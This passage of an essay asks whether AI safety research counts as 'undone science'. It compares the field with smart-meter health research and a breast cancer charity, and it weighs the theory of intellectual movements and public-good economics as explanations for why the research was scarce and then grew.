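Privacy concerns nevertheless got more of a response than health concerns. In 2010 California approved standards that required customers' consent before commercial third parties could receive data on their electricity use. Regulators did not recognise the health effects that many opponents feared from radio waves too weak to heat the body. Hess and Jonathan Coley write in the abstract of *Wireless smart meters and public acceptance* that research on the meters' social implications also concentrated on privacy, security and accuracy.

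One explanation is that a utility can protect its customers' data and still keep its meters, but might have to remove them if research proved they made people ill. Companies would then accept research that helps them improve a product and resist research that might force them to withdraw it. Mercer (2016) describes this kind of resistance from the World Health Organization's EMF Project, which promotes common safety limits for electromagnetic fields. In Mercer's account, the project trivialised local concerns by presenting the technology as inevitable, and promoted models of good science that suited its own regulatory agenda.

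Regulators may also have had a sound scientific reason to say no. Hess reports that experts were sharply divided on the health effects, and he deliberately takes no side. A regulator who thought the danger very unlikely could reasonably have spent the money on something else.

The opponents did win one important concession, the right of customers in all eight places to refuse a smart meter. In British Columbia this took a long campaign, during which protesters locked their old meters and the utility wrote that it would break the locks. But Hess chose the seven states because they had adopted such policies, so his study can't show how often opposition succeeds. Letting people refuse a meter can also satisfy them without anyone finding out whether their objections are right.

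AI companies can't offer the same concession to people who fear losing control of AI, because refusing a chatbot, unlike refusing a meter, wouldn't protect anyone from a catastrophe. The companies can instead pay for research that makes their products more reliable, as they already do. If the electricity companies are any guide, a claimant's demands matter more than his wealth. A study that delayed OpenAI's next model would cost the company the same whether a truck driver or a billionaire had asked for it.

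### Five cases

On every reading, the research must be missing and its absence must suit the agenda-setters (covered in the last column of the table). The subordinate-group and weaker-party readings each add a condition about the claimant.

| Case | Is the claimant from a subordinate group? | Is the claimant the weaker party? | Is research missing because that suits the agenda-setters? |
|---|---|---|---|
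| AI safety, about 2005 | No | Yes | Missing, but nobody clearly gained |
| AI safety, about 2016 | No | Mostly | Missing, mainly because academics doubted its value |
| AI safety, 2026 | Mostly no | Outsiders yes, company leaders only sometimes | Probably, on some topics |
| Present-harms research | Often | Usually | Probably, on some topics |
| A well-funded disease charity | Usually no | Not for research it can simply pay for | Not for the research it funds |

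AI safety was a poor example of undone science even when its supporters were weakest. In about 2005, hardly anyone was doing the research, and the people asking for it had little money and almost no standing among AI researchers. They were writers and philosophers rather than members of a subordinate group, but they were certainly the weaker party. However, the reason so little research was done does not fit the concept well. No company sold anything like the systems they feared, so a finding that such systems were dangerous would have done little harm to anyone's interests. Most academics seem to have ignored the subject because they found it implausible, which is ordinary neglect.

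By 2016 the field had rich donors and some researchers inside AI companies, but its supporters still had less power than the universities and federal agencies that controlled most research posts and grants. Safety research remained scarce, and even in 2019 the main conferences accepted very little of it. The companies let their staff publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which suggests that they were not afraid of the subject. Academic doubt is the better explanation for most of the scarcity, though a company might already have been less willing to publish research that made its own products look dangerous.

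In 2026 AI safety as a whole is too large and fast-growing to be generally ignored. Particular topics have a better claim to being undone science than the whole field ever had, because the companies now have a great deal to lose. These include experiments that could alarm regulators or delay a product, and studies that need records only a company holds. An academic who wants those records is the weaker party, and so is a donor who offers to pay for the study. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he isn't the weaker party when the missing research is there, but he may be when the research needs his competitors' cooperation, such as developing a way to verify that every company has slowed down.

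Some of the people who want research on present harms, such as jobseekers rejected by hiring software, fit the concept even if it requires that a subordinate group want the research. The professors who speak for them are better off, but still have less power than a company that won't share its records. Film studios suing over copyright fit less clearly. How much research is missing again varies by topic, and addiction to chatbots is a better example of undone science than bias in models.

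The British breast cancer charity shows how a group can go from asking for research to deciding what gets researched. The genetics research it funded wasn't missing, and the campaigners who wanted research into environmental causes had less power than the charity and its scientists. Whether the charity gained anything from the lack of environmental research is less clear. A rich charity could still be the weaker party in another dispute, such as one over a drug company's unpublished trial results that it needed. Similarly, Coefficient Giving is powerful relative to a researcher whose proposal it rejects, but much less so relative to an AI company that refuses access to its models.

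### When the money arrives

Two other theories could explain why AI safety research was scarce and then grew, without supposing that anybody gained from its absence. The first is in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), which aims to explain how groups of scholars change what their colleagues study. Frickel also helped to develop the idea of undone science.

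Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes the four propositions of Frickel and Gross's theory. An intellectual movement is more likely to begin when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas of their day. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources such as funding, jobs, equipment and prestige, and if it has places where members can spend time with potential recruits. Success also depends on presenting its ideas in a way that appeals to people already in the field. Frickel and Gross offered these propositions as a starting point and had not surveyed such movements comprehensively.

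AI safety fits Frickel and Gross's account of how movements succeed better than their account of how movements begin. Eliezer Yudkowsky was not a high-status AI researcher when he started, though Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton were when they joined later. The field grew after it obtained money, training programmes and web forums where newcomers could meet its members. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put the field's worries in terms familiar to machine learning researchers, which is the kind of appeal Frickel and Gross describe.

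MIRI, the non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, published the interview with Frickel, so people in AI safety knew of the theory before most of the money arrived. When Muehlhauser asked who might use such research, Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. He compared the theory to a recipe still under development. He thought it was a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science, because ideas also need people to organise support for them. The interview doesn't show that anyone at MIRI applied the theory.

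Economists would offer a simpler explanation, that AI safety research is a public good. Once someone publishes a way to make AI safer, everybody can benefit, including people who paid nothing. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth $1 to each of 300 million people. Its total value is thirty times its cost, but nobody will spend $10 million to gain $1, and each person can hope somebody else will pay. The study may never happen even if all 300 million people want it and no one has any reason to stop it.

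In this account, a billionaire's power can help solve the problem, because he may pay for the whole study if he values the safety of strangers. A government can do the same with taxes. But if a study is undone because its result would threaten a powerful company, a donor's money may not be enough.

The explanations therefore differ on what should happen as funding grows. If the main problem is that everyone waits for someone else to pay, donors should be able to fill the most valuable gaps first, including those where the results might embarrass a company, since such results are no less useful to the public. Each further million dollars should then buy slightly less public benefit. Frickel and colleagues also mention "decreasing social returns" in heavily researched areas as a reason to ask for less research there.

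Frickel and Gross's theory of scientific and intellectual movements predicts that money will bring more jobs, recruits and prestige, and that topics that appeal to existing researchers will grow fastest, whether or not they are the most valuable. They think such movements are temporary, so a successful one might end by becoming an ordinary part of its discipline. The theory of undone science predicts more selective growth. Money would support neglected research that companies don't object to, while research that threatens them would stay scarce or cause trouble for the people who do it.

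The growth of AI safety since 2022 is consistent with all these explanations. The large share of papers on interpretability and alignment training could reflect what appeals to machine learning researchers, what suits companies, or both. The big grants for control research at Redwood look more like donors funding valuable work that others had left undone. *Pacing the Frontier* also fits the public-good account well, because its signatories asked a government to support tools that every company might want but none would gain much by developing alone.

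A better test would be to offer to pay the full cost of a study that a company has neglected. The company should accept if it neglected the study only because other people would benefit, but should still refuse if it benefits from nobody knowing the answer. A refusal wouldn't prove that it benefits from this ignorance, because it might want to protect its customers' privacy or keep its models secure. Repeated refusals of studies that dealt with those concerns would be much more convincing.

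Until someone tries this, the public-good account probably better explains why the whole field was short of money. It needs fewer assumptions and explains why powerful people would ask for more research than they were willing to pay for. The theory of undone science is more useful where a company controls something that money alone can't buy, such as its records or its unreleased models.

### Rich people with favourite projects

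If billionaires can be claimants, any of them could call a favourite project undone science and present himself as an underdog. A billionaire who wants to live to 150 might say that science has neglected ageing because drug companies earn more from treating its symptoms. He might be right about the companies, but he could also just want other people to help pay for his project.

The absence reading is most open to this abuse, because it puts no condition on who makes the claim. The weaker-party reading offers some protection. If a study needs only money and the claimant can pay for it himself, his complaint that it remains undone is mostly about his own choices. He has a better case when somebody else controls what the study needs. By this standard, Moskovitz couldn't plausibly complain that nobody will fund a $1 million paper on the theory of alignment, but he could complain that a company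 won't allow independent tests of its models.

Moore and Strasser (2022), in *Science & Dissent*, deal with a similar problem. They want to study people who use science to challenge existing political and technological arrangements, so they exclude those who attack a scientific consensus but support those arrangements. Their example is climate change deniers, who may call themselves rebels against mainstream science but help the fossil fuel industry carry on as before.

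Applied to AI, their rule would separate people who call for the same kind of research. A marcher who wants companies to stop until scientists know how to control superintelligence is challenging the current arrangement, while an executive who wants safety research so that his company can release its next model sooner is mostly supporting it. The executive's call is therefore a weaker example of dissent, whatever the research might achieve.

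The rule is harder to apply to people such as Amodei, who has called for slower releases while his company builds more powerful systems. It also requires someone to decide which arrangement is dominant, and the answer can change. Moore and Strasser acknowledge that it can be important to study both kinds of contrarian the same way. For AI safety, that would mean asking protesters and chief executives for the same proof of a research gap and its cause.

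### Research that may not be worth doing

AI safety research could be undone science and still not do any good, because the people who ask for undone science may be wrong about the danger. For example, research on the health effects of smart meters could be undone science even if the meters' radio waves are harmless, although a study showing that they are might still be useful by settling the argument.

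Companies might be avoiding AI safety research that would embarrass them even if Yann LeCun is right that the danger is overblown. Evidence about who gains from this gap in research can't show how likely AI is to escape human control.

Safety research could also do harm. Training chatbots on human ratings made them more useful, which probably encouraged companies to invest more in building powerful AI. Some people in AI safety regret this, while others think the safer behaviour was worth it. Both sides could still agree on who wanted the research and who paid for it.

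A funder therefore needs to estimate what a study would change. Suppose a study costs $5 million and has a 2% chance of leading to a decision that prevents $1 billion of harm. Its expected benefit is $20 million, so it is well worth doing. If the chance is only 0.2%, the expected benefit is $2 million and the money would be better spent elsewhere. A company might have the same reason to block the study in both cases.
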